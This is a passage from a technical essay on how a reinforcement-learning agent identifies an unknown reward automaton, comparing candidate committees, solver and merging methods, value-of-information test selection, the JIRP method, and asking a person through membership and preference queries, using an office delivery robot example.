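In the office example, eight two-state automata fit the first two episodes. With the loop rule, only two remain, C ("coffee only") and "mail at any time". Both predict success for mco, so that trace scores zero for disagreement, although three of the eight predict failure. The two remaining automata disagree about co. Suppose the robot runs co and fails, because the true rule is B ("both, either order"). The solver now lists only "mail at any time". Disagreement is zero for every trace, so the agent has no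 reason to test further, but four two-state automata still fit the episodes, and all of them are wrong.

Leaving the unused transitions free solves this problem but makes the list longer. An agent can also use the solver to check whether candidates in the version space disagree about a trace. It adds the trace to the data as a success and searches for an automaton that fits, then does the same with the trace as a failure. If both searches succeed, the two automata must disagree about that trace. This takes two hard searches per trace and doesn't show whether the split is even or one candidate against thousands.

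### Evolving, merging and sampling

Bongard and Lipson need no solver, because they evolve their candidates. But their two separate populations are both selected for accuracy and small size, so they can settle on the same simple rule. The preference for small automata does help, though. In one run with an eight-state target, they removed it and raised the cap from 16 to 80 states. The candidates grew, and none labelled every string correctly in 100 rounds. Evolved candidates also may not fit all the known strings. When a population's best automaton gets some of them wrong, part of the disagreement comes from an unfinished search rather than missing evidence.

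State merging is fast and produces one automaton per run. *Human in the Loop* (2017) explains that the choice of merges depends on parameters the user can set, so a learner can build a committee by changing the parameters or breaking ties at random. But some of the resulting automata may accept the same language. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) varied the merging threshold on one simple language. A loose threshold gave an incorrect automaton that accepted only the empty string, a tighter one gave an almost minimal automaton for the right language, and the strictest gave a correct automaton with many redundant states. The three runs therefore produced automata for only two different languages.

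Ties matter most when there is little data. After the robot's first two episodes, the tree has three states before the office: no pickups, c, and cm. Merging the first two gives "mail at any time", and merging the last two gives C. The data support both merges equally. The version Bongard and Lipson tested merges the pair that comes first in a fixed order, so it would return the same automaton every time.

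The remaining method is to sample automata in proportion to their probability, which is what the argument for query by committee assumes. A standard way to do this is a random walk:

1. Start from an automaton that fits the data.
2. Propose a random change to one transition or to one state's outcome.
3. Reject the change if the new automaton contradicts an observation.
4. Otherwise accept it with probability min(1, w_new / w_old), where w is the weight the agent gives each automaton.

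If the walk can reach every consistent automaton, in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its weight. This can take many steps, because successive samples are nearly identical and some automata can be reached only through a few others. To get from C to D ("mail last"), the walk needs at least three changes, and it has to make mail count from the starting state before it makes coffee stop counting. In the other order, it passes through an automaton that never succeeds, which the data rule out. With larger automata, regions of the version space may be cut off from each other. An agent that allows for noisy outcomes can give an automaton that the data would otherwise rule out a low weight instead of zero, so the walk can pass through it.

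### What duplicates do to the vote

Suppose a learner draws its committee at random from the 972 three-state automata that fit the robot's first two episodes. These automata express only 249 different rules, and some rules appear many more times than others.

| Rule | States it needs | Copies among the 972 |
|---|---|---|
| any pickup at all | 2 | 92 |
| C: coffee only | 2 | 64 |
| D: mail last | 2 | 52 |
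| A: coffee, then mail | 3 | 2 |

The eight rules that need two states have 490 copies in total, so they would fill half the committee. Each of the other 241 rules has two copies. The result is a strong but unintended preference for simple rules, which also affects the vote. For mo, two thirds of the candidates predict success when copies are counted, compared with 57 percent when each rule is counted once. For mco, the share drops from 56 percent to 45 percent, which reverses the majority prediction.

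The learner can remove the distortion by reducing every candidate to its minimal form, numbering the states in a fixed order and deleting repeats. This works because each rule has exactly one minimal automaton, apart from the names of its states, a result that Domaratzki and colleagues cite. A random walk can use the same fact by recording only minimal automata and dividing the weight of each by (n − 1)!, so that the copies of an automaton together count once. The learner can then favour small automata through weights it chooses deliberately.

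Duplicates leave a committee with fewer different machines than members, even when every machine has the same number of copies. In the patrol task of Shehab and colleagues, the correct machine appeared in 36 versions, because its states could be named in six ways and its events in six ways. If the other solutions also came in 36 versions, the 1,152 solutions at the start were 32 different machines. A random committee of 100 would then contain about 31 of them, and a committee of 50 about 25.

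### Two members or a hundred

Let p be the share of the version space that predicts success for a trace. Two randomly drawn members disagree about the trace with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent for an even split and 9.5 percent for a lopsided split of 95 to 5. With a committee of two, every trace on which the members disagree scores 1, whether the split is even or lopsided. If there are twenty lopsided traces for every even one, about four out of five of the traces on which the two members disagree will be lopsided.

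With 100 members, the agent can estimate the size of the split. The estimate of p is off by about five percentage points when the split is even, but this error matters little because a vote of 45 to 55 is still worth 0.993 bits. A minority of 5 percent has at least one member in more than 99 percent of committees, but a minority of 1 percent is missing from 37 percent of them, so the agent can still miss rare candidates.

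The benefit of adding members shrinks beyond about a hundred. In the patrol task, doubling the committee from 100 to 200 helped only four more of the 30 trials to finish. Another reason to keep a committee small is that members can take a lot of computation to produce. Bongard and Lipson gave their program the same computing budget as a rival. By their formula, 100 labels leave room for 138 automata, or 69 in each of the two populations. A hundred isolated populations would have one automaton each and nothing to evolve. Bongard and Lipson expect more populations to improve their results, but they did not test this.

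Comparing predictions takes little computation by contrast, since running a trace through 100 automata takes 100 table look-ups per event. Removing a member that an episode contradicts takes no extra computation. The learner has to call the solver again only when too few members are left, and a committee of 100 that loses half its members in each episode still has about 12 after three episodes.

### When the true automaton is not among the candidates

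All of these methods assume that the true automaton is among those the learner considers. If the cap on states is too low, every candidate is wrong, and they may all make the same wrong predictions.

Suppose the true rule is B, which needs four states before the office, and the learner allows three. The robot has run five traces, of which cmo and mco succeeded and o, co and mo failed. Nine three-state rules fit these results. In all of them, the first pickup of any kind moves the automaton to a second state and the next pickup moves it to a third, from which the office gives success. They differ only in what a third pickup does. The robot therefore tests cmco and cmmo. Both succeed, which leaves only the rule "at least two pickups".

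That rule is wrong, because two coffees are not enough under B. But all nine candidates predicted success for cco from the start, so an agent choosing by disagreement would never run it. The agent discovers the mistake only if it happens to fetch two coffees, perhaps because a second coffee is closer than the mail. When cco fails, the solver proves that no three-state automaton fits the data, so the learner can raise the cap to four and search again, as Xu and colleagues do.

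An agent that picks episodes on which its candidates disagree avoids those on which they agree but are wrong, so waiting for a contradiction is risky. Bongard and Lipson's outline of their method ends with a check of the best model on inputs it hasn't seen, and the learner resumes searching if the check fails. For the same reason, an agent can occasionally run an episode on a random trace. It can also keep a few candidates with one state more than the data require. Here a single four-state candidate such as B would have put cco on the list of disputed traces. A complete search at the higher cap takes far more computation, because moving from three states to four multiplies the number of automata by about 1,700 when there are three events.

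A missing event produces different symptoms. Suppose stepping on a decoration ruins the delivery, as in the tasks of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, but the robot has no detector for decorations. One run of cmo succeeds and another fails. As with noisy rewards, no automaton can reproduce both outcomes, so adding states doesn't help, and the learner can detect this by comparing traces, without calling the solver. If no trace occurs twice, the smallest automaton that fits keeps growing as episodes accumulate, because it needs more states to fit outcomes that the recorded events don't explain. Wrong outcome reports have the same effect.

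To separate these explanations, the learner can check how many reports would have to be wrong for an automaton of a given size to fit. Ulyantsev and colleagues adapted their formula to let the solver change a limited number of labels. The solver can then prove that no automaton of that size fits even with those changes. The proofs are slow, averaging 12 seconds for five states and 995 seconds for seven when the solver could change 1 percent of the labels. An evolutionary search can't provide such a proof, since failing to find an automaton doesn't show that none exists.

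If an event is missing, the learner needs a richer description of what happened. In the work of Shehab and colleagues, the solver groups the squares of the grid into events. This removes the risk that the designer forgot an event, but it enlarges the search. With 16 squares, four possible events and four machine states, there are about a billion ways to assign events to squares (the first square's event is fixed) and about four billion ways to set the machine's transitions. The learner has to search the combinations of the two.

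### When the computing pays for itself

Keeping a committee is worthwhile if

episodes saved × cost of one episode > extra computing time,

with both sides in the same unit, such as seconds or money. The number of episodes saved is the uncertain part. In the earlier comparison of waiting with aiming, an agent that knew its environment saved about 98 episodes by aiming for a trace that appears in 1 percent of ordinary episodes. Take 63 seconds as the computing time, which is what the faster solver needed to list every smallest 12-state automaton from 60 strings. The break-even point is then 63/98, or about 0.64 seconds per episode.

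A simple simulator might run an episode in a hundredth of a second, so the 98 episodes would take about one second and the agent should continue with ordinary episodes. The committee would save time only if the informative trace appeared less than about once in 6,300 episodes. This can happen with long orderings, so a fast simulator alone doesn't rule out using the committee. A robot that needs three minutes for each delivery and reset would take almost five hours to run the 98 episodes. Running the solver would make sense even if the committee saved only one episode, and the solver can run while the robot drives back to its starting place.

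The same rule applies each time the committee grows. If going from 2 members to 100 takes another minute and saves one delivery, the larger committee is worthwhile for the robot, but in the simulator it would have to save 6,000 episodes to justify the extra minute.

Finding the smallest automata becomes too slow for robots too when the automata are large. Between 10 and 20 states, the time to find one smallest automaton grew about elevenfold. If that growth continued, finding a 40-state automaton would take about 32 hours on the same machine, as long as more than 600 deliveries. Ulyantsev and colleagues used a processor that is now old, so the practical limit has probably risen by some states, but growth this fast soon uses up any gain in speed. Beyond that limit, a learner has to rely on state merging or evolution, which produce a committee that represents the version space less well. These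 methods take less computing time but also save fewer episodes, because the episodes the committee selects are less informative.

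## Does every disagreement need to be settled?

In the office example, the trace cmo succeeds under all four candidates, so the robot can earn its reward in every future episode without knowing which automaton is right. Testing co or mco instead risks losing the reward for that episode. The risk is worthwhile only if the result may lead to a more efficient plan, or if someone will later use the automaton for another purpose.

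### What a test is worth in reward

Suppose that a success is worth 20 points and each step costs 1. Fetching both items takes 12 steps in either order, fetching only coffee takes 5 and fetching only mail takes 6. Each plan then earns the following points per episode:

| Plan | if A (coffee, then mail) | if B (both, either order) | if C (coffee only) | if D (mail last) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
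| cmo | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| co | −5 | −5 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| mo | −6 | −6 | −6 | 14 | −1 |
| mco | −12 | 8 | 8 | −12 | −2 |

If the candidates are equally likely, trying co once gives up 8 points on average, because the robot could have earned 8 with cmo. There is a one-in-four chance that C is the true automaton, in which case every later episode earns 15 points instead of 8. The expected benefit is 1.75 points per later episode, so the trial is worthwhile if at least five more episodes follow.

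This reasoning uses the value of information, which is the expected improvement in later decisions that a test brings. If π stands for a plan and y for the outcome of test x, the value per later episode is

value(x) = Σ_y P(y) max_π E[return of π | y] − max_π E[return of π].

The second term is what the best plan earns without the test, here 8 points. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, point out that new knowledge changes the agent's future reward only if it changes the agent's policy. Learning an action's true return can help if an action that seemed inferior proves to be the best, or if the action that seemed best proves worse than the runner-up. Their agent chooses the action with the highest sum of expected return and value of learning its true return. For whole plans with n later episodes, the sum is 8 for cmo and 0 + 1.75n for co, so co is again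 the better choice from n = 5.

The trace mco splits the candidates evenly, but it takes as many steps as cmo, so it can never be the shorter plan. If mco succeeds, B and C remain, and co would earn only 5 points on average. If it fails, A and D remain, and mo would earn 4. The robot would return to cmo in both cases, so on its own the test has a value of zero.

| Test | Bits about the automaton | Bits about the best plan | Points given up | Benefit per later episode | Later episodes needed |
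|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| co | 0.811 | 0.811 | 8 | 1.75 | 5 |
| mo | 0.811 | 0.811 | 9 | 1.5 | 7 |
| mco | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | never pays alone |

The third column measures uncertainty about the plan instead of the automaton. Since cmo is a best plan under both A and B, the probabilities are 1/2 for cmo and 1/4 each for co and mo, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Either outcome of mco leaves two equally likely plans, or 1 bit. Half of the information from mco therefore concerns a difference that doesn't affect what the robot should do.

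### Tests that pay only in combination

The last column treats each test as the only one the robot will run. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that finding the best next test requires considering every possible sequence of tests, and that practitioners avoid this by assuming there will be only one more. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies the same shortcut as the main limitation of the approach of Dearden and colleagues.

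The shortcut undervalues mo, for example. Considered alone, mo is worth trying only if at least seven episodes follow. But if mo fails, C becomes more likely and co becomes a better test. If the robot plans to follow a failed mo with co, mo is worth trying with only five later episodes.

Planning ahead also gives mco some value, because its outcome shows whether to try co or mo next. Suppose ten episodes follow the first test. Compared with never testing, starting with mco and then trying the one short plan still possible earns 15.75 more points on average, while starting with co, and trying mo if co fails, earns 17.5 more. The trials lose 13.5 points on average in both cases, but if C is true, starting with co reveals it one episode earlier. So mco, the test that yields the most bits, is the worst of the three openings even when the robot plans the whole sequence.

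### Asking only about differences that matter

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same principle with a robot that collects food on a small grid and can ask a person to rate each item. The items are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, but only two routes could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn.

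Lindner and colleagues considered scoring questions by how much they reveal about which policy is best, as in the third column above. They rejected this score because there are too many possible policies and because it gives as much weight to a choice between two nearly equal policies as to a choice between a good one and a bad one. Instead, they keep a few policies that might be best, find the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, and ask the question that reveals most about this difference.

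The experiments used simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated 20 clips of their behaviour. The table shows how far the final policy's return fell short of the best return.

| How the learner chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

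Choosing questions to learn the most about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random. The method of Lindner and colleagues found much better policies, although the reward function it learned wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. Their method took about 40 hours of computing per run, while the others took two or three hours. Its advantage was small in a simple driving simulator, and it did worse than random questions in a few standard movement tasks.

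*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) treats the case closest to a committee, in which each candidate predicts every outcome with certainty. It defines the decision region of a plan as the set of candidates for which that plan is good enough. The learner can stop once a single region contains every remaining candidate. In the office, if only the best plan is good enough, the region of cmo contains A and B, the region of co contains only C, and the region of mo contains only D.

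Splitting the candidates as evenly as possible can be a slow way to reach this point. Suppose 1,024 candidates differ in ten independent yes-or-no details, each with its own test, and only one detail affects the best plan. Every test yields exactly 1 bit, so a learner that chooses tests by the number of bits they yield has no reason to prefer one. If it picks at random, it takes 5.5 tests on average to reach the detail that matters.

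The algorithm of Javdani and colleagues avoids this by linking candidates that no single plan would suit. When the regions don't overlap, each link joins two candidates. A test cuts a link if it eliminates either candidate, and the learner runs the test it expects to cut the most links. The office example has five links, since every pair except A and B needs different plans. The trace mco cuts four of them whether it succeeds or fails. The trace co cuts five if it succeeds and three if it fails, or 3.5 on average.

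So this rule also starts with mco, although starting with co identifies the best plan in 1.75 tests on average and starting with mco takes two. The rule counts tests but ignores the points each one gives up. If the robot divides the links cut by those points, co scores 0.44 and mco 0.40, so co becomes the first choice. Javdani and colleagues prove that their rule needs at most k ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many tests as the best strategy, where k is the number of candidates in each link and p_min is the smallest probability of any candidate. They note that the results extend to tests with unequal costs.

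### Acting on one automaton until an outcome contradicts it

An agent can also work without a committee. In JIRP ("joint inference of reward machines and policies"), a method by Xu and colleagues, the agent acts on a single automaton as if it were correct.

1. The agent starts with any automaton and a separate Q-table for each of its states.
2. It runs an ε-greedy episode, choosing actions from the table for the automaton's current state. After every action it updates that table with the reward it received. It updates the other tables with the rewards that the automaton predicts for their states, so one step of experience trains all of them.
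3. If the rewards match the automaton's predictions, the agent continues with the next episode.
4. If they don't match, the agent stores the trace and its rewards as a counterexample. It then finds the smallest automaton that reproduces every stored counterexample, resets the Q-tables and continues.

The agent stores only the episodes that contradict its current automaton, which keeps the solver's problem small but discards evidence. An agent that failed at o before its first success may have to fail there again, because its first automaton predicted that failure and so the agent didn't store the episode.

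The convergence proof of Xu and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Every counterexample is new, because the current automaton reproduced all the earlier ones.
2. The true automaton fits every counterexample. Since the agent always takes a smallest automaton that fits, it never takes one larger than the true one.
3. The agent never returns to an automaton it has dropped, because the counterexample that ruled it out remains in the store.
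4. There are finitely many automata up to the true size, so the revisions must stop at some point.
5. Suppose the last automaton were wrong about some attainable trace. If episodes are long enough, it would also be wrong about a trace that fits in one episode. Random actions give each such trace a positive probability, so the agent would eventually run it and revise again, which contradicts step 4.
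6. The last automaton therefore predicts the right rewards on all attainable traces, and Q-learning with it converges to an optimal policy.

The proof requires a smallest automaton at every revision, but the experiments didn't use one. To save time, Xu and colleagues replaced the solver with a fast state-merging method and acknowledged that the guarantee then no longer holds. They also revised the automaton only once every 30 or 100 episodes, and kept the Q-table of any state that behaved identically in the old and new automata. These last two changes don't affect the guarantee.

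The experiments compared JIRP with Q-learning given a flag for each event that had occurred, and with a hierarchical method that learned to choose among subtasks. Each result comes from ten runs.

| Setting | JIRP reached an optimal policy within | The other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Driving under right-of-way rules | 100,000 steps | near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps |
| Office grid, four tasks | 150,000 steps | 60 percent of the optimum after 200,000 |
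| Minecraft-like grid, four tasks | 400,000 steps | 50 percent of the optimum after 600,000 |

In the driving task, a car must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and must not stop on priority roads. A flag that shows whether the car has ever stopped can't represent this rule. The results therefore show that learning an automaton is useful, but not whether waiting for contradictions takes more or fewer episodes than choosing tests.

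In a typical run of the driving task, JIRP ended with a machine that differs from the true one but gives the same rewards on every trace attainable on that map. In the office example above, a robot that has settled on A when B is true also loses no reward, even though it could produce mco, because both orders take 12 steps. If getting the mail first took only 9 steps, the robot would lose 3 points per episode until random actions happened to produce mco.

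JIRP can choose its tests well by accident, since it tries co and mo before settling on cmo, much like the best sequence above. But it would also try co with a single episode left, when cmo is worth 8 points more on average. The opposite mistake, skipping a useful test, occurs when only a larger automaton allows a shortcut. If three mail pickups also counted as success and were quicker, an agent acting on A would have no reason to try them.

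A method driven by contradictions also depends on accurate event detectors. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues give an example in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) in which a robot misjudges where the coffee, the office and the obstacles are, and no reward machine over those events can express its task. Their version of JIRP keeps a probability for each event at each location and updates it after every sensor reading. When these probabilities change enough, the agent discards its automaton, Q-tables and counterexamples and starts again. Verginis and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the automaton and using the last one that fitted if the solver finds none within that limit, because otherwise the solver may keep looking for an automaton that doesn't exist.

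### When the agent can stop

An agent with a committee can use one of these rules:

- **One automaton left.** The agent tests until all remaining candidates are the same automaton with its states renamed. Shehab and colleagues use this rule and say that it may be unnecessarily strict. If A and B agree on everything the robot can do, as in the one-way corridor, the agent never stops.
- **Agreement on all attainable traces.** The agent stops when a search of the candidates' product with the environment finds no disagreement. JIRP converges to this kind of agreement with the true automaton, but the agent can't tell when it has arrived, because a long run without contradictions may only mean that it hasn't yet tried the right trace.
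- **One policy that is best under every candidate.** The agent computes the best policy for each candidate and checks what it would earn under all the others. In the office, the robot stops when co and mo have both failed. A and B still disagree about mco, but cmo is a best plan under both.

The last rule lets the owner accept some loss. The plan cmo is at most 7 points worse than the best plan, so an owner who accepts a loss of 7 points per episode needs no tests. An owner who accepts a loss of 6 needs only the test of co, because the loss under D is 6.

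For future work, Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping when all candidates are policy-equivalent, meaning that their optimal policies lead to the same behaviour after every history. Those policies are optimised with a bonus for randomness, so the robot would sometimes fetch the mail first under B, and would do so less often under A. A and B are therefore not policy-equivalent, although a single plan is best for both. Similarly, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that a policy that takes every optimal action with some probability determines the reward up to changes that preserve which policies are optimal. A robot that needs only one good plan can ignore other differences as well.

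All of these rules can fail if the committee doesn't contain the true automaton or one equivalent to it.

### Reasons to identify the automaton anyway

The best plan depends on the map as well as the task, and the map may change. Lindner and colleagues say their method may not be the best choice for learning a reward that generalises, because they designed it for a single environment. They also cite Ng and Russell's argument that a reward function describes desired behaviour more robustly than a policy does.

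Suppose someone opens a second door to the mail room, and mco now takes 7 steps. If B is true, the robot could earn 13 points per episode instead of 8. An agent that kept only A would expect mco to fail and continue with cmo, while one that kept both candidates would see that they now lead to different plans. Trying mco would give up 5 points on average and gain an average of 2.5 in each later episode, so the test would be worthwhile if more than two episodes followed. On the old map, the same test would have given up 10 points. The robot therefore does better to keep both candidates and wait than to test them in advance.

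Waiting to test doesn't work if the robot can't test after the change. Suppose it will make a single delivery in each new building, and mco takes 7 steps in all of them. Knowing beforehand whether A or B is true is worth 2.5 points per building, so a test on the old map that loses 10 points breaks even at four buildings. Similarly, if the first robot shares its result with five others that will each make one delivery in the same office, its trial of co is worthwhile even if it makes no more deliveries itself.

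An agent may also reuse parts of an automaton in a new task. Xu and colleagues prove that two automaton states have the same optimal Q-values in a given environment if they give the same rewards on every sequence of events, and suggest using this to transfer Q-tables between tasks. The proof requires agreement on every sequence, so an automaton that is right only about the sequences seen in one task is a weaker basis for transfer.

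People may also want to read the automaton. Someone who sees only A would conclude that the mail must come after the coffee, and might arrange the office around a rule that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues print the machines their method learned, but they didn't test how readers interpreted them. If separating A from B takes more effort than it is worth, the agent can show the reader both automata and the trace mco, where they differ, so that the reader doesn't mistake an untested detail for a requirement.

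## When is it better to ask a person than to run the episode?

The office robot gives up 8 points on average if it runs co to find out whether coffee alone is enough. If the office manager knows the task, the robot can ask instead. A question doesn't use up an episode, but it takes the manager's time, and the manager may answer wrongly. The answer can also differ from the episode's outcome even when nobody makes a mistake, because the two give information about different things.

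### What is rewarded and what is wanted

Asking a person can show what they want when the environment rewards something else. Suppose the manager wants both coffee and mail (candidate B), but the reward comes from a scale on the desk that registers a success whenever the robot puts something on it. The robot starts with the eight two-state automata that fit its first two episodes. It runs co, then cco and mo, and earns a reward each time. These three episodes identify the rule "any pickup at all", which is the rule the scale follows, so the robot brings only coffee from then on, even though the manager also wants mail.

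Compared with choosing episodes at random, choosing by disagreement helps an agent learn more quickly whatever rule produces the outcomes, even a faulty one. If a faulty scale determines every outcome, running more episodes can't expose the fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* cites a 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues that learning is impossible in general when rewards can be corrupted arbitrarily.

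If the robot asks the manager whether co counts as success, the manager says no. No automaton can reproduce both this answer and the reward for co, so storing them together leaves the robot with an empty version space. The robot should keep a separate record for each source. If the records conflict on a trace, either the sensor is faulty or the manager made a mistake, and the robot can ask about that trace again.

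Asking a person doesn't help if nobody knows the rule. For example, if nobody knows which sequence of buttons makes an unfamiliar coffee machine pour, a robot has to find out by pressing them.

### What a question saves

Suppose the scale works properly, so the reward matches what the manager wants, and each question takes manager time worth q points. If the answers are always right, asking about co is better than running it whenever q is below 9.75, because the robot avoids giving up 8 points on the trial and gains an average of 1.75 points by knowing the answer one episode earlier.

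If the manager is wrong one time in ten, a yes raises the probability of C ("coffee only") from 25 to 75 percent. Running co then earns 10 points on average, compared with 8 for cmo, so the robot should run it, and it will learn from the outcome whether the manager was right. A wrong no is worse than a wrong yes, because the robot then keeps running cmo and misses the shorter trip. Because of such misses, the robot gains 1.575 points per later episode instead of 1.75. Even with no penalty for asking, running co without asking is better only if about 50 or more episodes follow.

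Asking a person also spares the robot from having to produce the trace, which for mco may take hundreds of episodes to learn. The person can even judge traces that are impossible on the current map or too dangerous to run. The robot that makes one delivery in each new building recovered the points it lost by running mco on the old map, to separate A ("coffee, then mail") from B, only after four buildings. If it loses 2 points by asking a question instead, it recovers them at the first building, provided that the answer is right.

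### Judging traces that nobody has run

Software designers often have no choice but to ask, because they must decide what a program should do before the program exists. Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, learn an automaton for a planned system from scenarios, which are traces that a future user marks as acceptable or not. One of their examples is a train controller that starts and stops the train and opens the doors. Their learner uses state merging but checks each merge with the user:

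1. It compares the automaton before the merge with the automaton after it.
2. It generates traces that the merged automaton accepts and the current one doesn't.
3. It asks the user about each of these traces. For example, once the train has started and stopped, can the controller start it again?
4. If the user accepts all of them, the learner keeps the merge. If the user rejects one, the learner adds it to the unacceptable scenarios and starts again.

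The automata before and after the merge are in effect a committee of two, and each question concerns a trace on which they disagree.

In the train example, the learner needed 20 questions, and the right answer to 17 was no. When it compared all the possible merges before trying the best supported one, an approach Lang and colleagues call blue-fringe, it learned the same automaton with three questions. Dupont and colleagues suggest that users may also find the shorter dialogue more appealing, because most of its questions ask them to confirm something.

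The user can give more information than a yes or no by marking where a scenario goes wrong. If the disputed part has three events, there are four possible replies (acceptable throughout, or wrong at the first, second or third event), so one reply can provide up to 2 bits.

Some of the questions were odd, such as one in which an alarm signal reached the controller although no passenger had pressed the alarm button. An agent that knows its environment can filter out such questions by searching the product of its candidates and the map. Dupont and colleagues use background knowledge in a similar way. If the user states which events open and close the doors, the learner never merges an open-door state with a closed-door state, and it asks fewer questions.

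This method tests only the generalisations its merges produce. In the office, the learner would ask about mo, because merging the starting state with the state after coffee makes mail alone sufficient, and then about co. If the manager wants B, both answers are no and no merges remain. The resulting automaton has no transition for picking up mail first, so the learner never asks about mco, the trace that separates A from B.

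### Performing a trace for someone to judge

Some tasks are easier for a person to judge by watching. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot performed the behaviour it was asking about, and the teacher said whether it was acceptable. Each question takes a full episode, but the teacher's judgement replaces the reward signal.

The robot assigns probabilities to candidate rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and time. Each rule combines clauses such as "never place the fork" and "don't place the bowl before the plate". The robot starts from a few demonstrations, then chooses a performance whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to one half. To do this, it builds the product of its candidate rules, picks the final state whose verdict is most uncertain, and learns a policy that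 reaches that state.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.3 to "plate, then bowl, no fork" and 0.7 to "bowl, no fork". Both rules accept a performance that places the plate and then the bowl, and both reject any that uses the fork. The robot therefore places only the bowl, which the first rule rejects and the second accepts, and waits for the verdict.

In simulations by Ankit Shah and colleagues, a robot had to visit up to five places in an order it didn't know and avoid up to five others. After two demonstrations, it received one to six more examples, which were further demonstrations, judgements of random performances, or judgements of performances the robot had chosen. The researchers ran 200 simulations for each number of examples. They measured how similar the robot's belief was to the true rule by dividing the number of clauses in both by the number in either. Judgements of performances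 the robot had chosen gave the highest median similarity, and their lead grew with the number of examples.

Robots that learned only from demonstrations became about as certain as those that chose their performances, but they were often certain of the wrong rule. The formula for updating the probabilities favours strict rules, because each additional clause doubles the credit a rule gets for an accepted demonstration. If a teacher happens to place the plate first in five demonstrations, a rule that requires this order gains a factor of 32 over one that doesn't. Repeated demonstrations can therefore mislead the robot, whereas repeating cmo in the office taught the agent nothing. The robot could correct the mistake by placing the bowl without the plate.

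Shah and colleagues then tested the method with 27 people, 15 in the laboratory and 12 by video link. They excluded three other laboratory participants because the robot's hardware failed. Each participant gave two demonstrations of setting a table with up to five objects, judged three performances that the robot had chosen, and watched three final ones.

| | All five objects, three of them in a fixed order | Two required objects in order, two optional, one forbidden |
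|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Robots that set the table correctly in every final performance | 21 | 6 |
| True rule ranked most likely | 14 | 2 |
| Most likely rule wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Median similarity to the true rule | 0.87 | 0.78 |

A robot that placed all five objects in random order would have done the first task correctly one time in six, so luck doesn't explain the correct tables. But the results are weaker evidence about the rules the robots learned, because each robot plans its final performances to satisfy as many of its likely rules as it can. It can therefore succeed without identifying the right rule, just as cmo succeeds under all four office candidates.

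The study also had no group that taught the robot with demonstrations alone, so only the simulations show an advantage for choosing the questions. The researchers assumed that every judgement was correct. Participants also taught a task that the experimenters had defined, which is probably easier to judge consistently than a goal they had only partly worked out themselves.

### Which of these two is better?

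Another option is to show a person two traces and ask which is better. This is called a preference query. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Ameesh Shah and colleagues (2023) combine preference queries with membership queries, which ask a yes-or-no question about a single example. They argue that people answer comparisons more accurately. Two of the three studies they cite concern rating scales in developmental research and the assessment of medical images, so they are only indirect evidence about traces.

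The method assumes that a person never prefers a trace that fails to one that succeeds. If the manager prefers trace y to trace x, the learner can therefore eliminate every candidate under which x succeeds and y fails. Suppose the robot asks the manager to compare co with mo:

| Manager's answer | Candidates eliminated |
|---|---|
| co is better | D ("mail last") |
| mo is better | C |
| equally good | C and D |
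| can't compare them | none |

Both traces fail under A and B, so the value of the question depends on how the manager ranks failures. If the manager considers all failures equally bad, the three answers separate C, D and the pair A and B, which gives 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit from a membership query about mco. If the manager picks one of two failures at random, the comparison gives only 0.5 bits.

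Comparisons can't completely replace membership queries. Any ranking is compatible with both "everything succeeds" and "nothing succeeds", so comparisons alone never eliminate either rule. They may also fail to separate two rules if one accepts everything the other does, as B does with A. If A is true and the robot asks the manager to compare cmo with mco, the manager prefers cmo. But that answer also fits B, because a manager who accepts both orders may still prefer one.

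At the other extreme, if a person could rank 1,000 traces from worst to best, the learner would need only about ten membership queries to find where failure turns into success. But producing the ranking would take at least about 8,500 comparisons, so it makes sense only if each comparison takes very little effort.

### Choosing the type of question

Ameesh Shah and colleagues let the user set a penalty a for each membership query and a penalty b for each preference query. In each round, the learner chooses between the two types.

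1. It finds two candidate automata that fit all the answers so far, and up to four traces that include one on which the two disagree.
2. From these traces, it picks the membership query and the preference query that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
3. It estimates a loss for each query, using the formula loss = (price of the query / higher of the two prices) × (candidates left / candidates before).
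4. Two built-in advisers recommend a query type. One looks at the worst-case loss and ignores the possibility that the person can't compare the traces. The other looks at the average loss of each type in earlier rounds.
5. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best, decides which adviser to follow. It then draws the query type at random, with the odds that this adviser gives.

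If the true automaton is among the candidates, the learner provably finds it after a finite number of queries, because there is always some chance of a useful membership query.

When query prices differ greatly, the loss formula can give a lower loss to a query that removes no candidates than to one that removes many. If a membership query costs 8 and a preference query costs 1, a membership query that removes half of the candidates has a loss of 0.5, while a preference query that removes none has a loss of 0.125. Ameesh Shah and colleagues expect the adviser that uses past losses to turn to membership queries when preference queries keep failing, but at these prices a preference query that removes nothing still has the lower loss.

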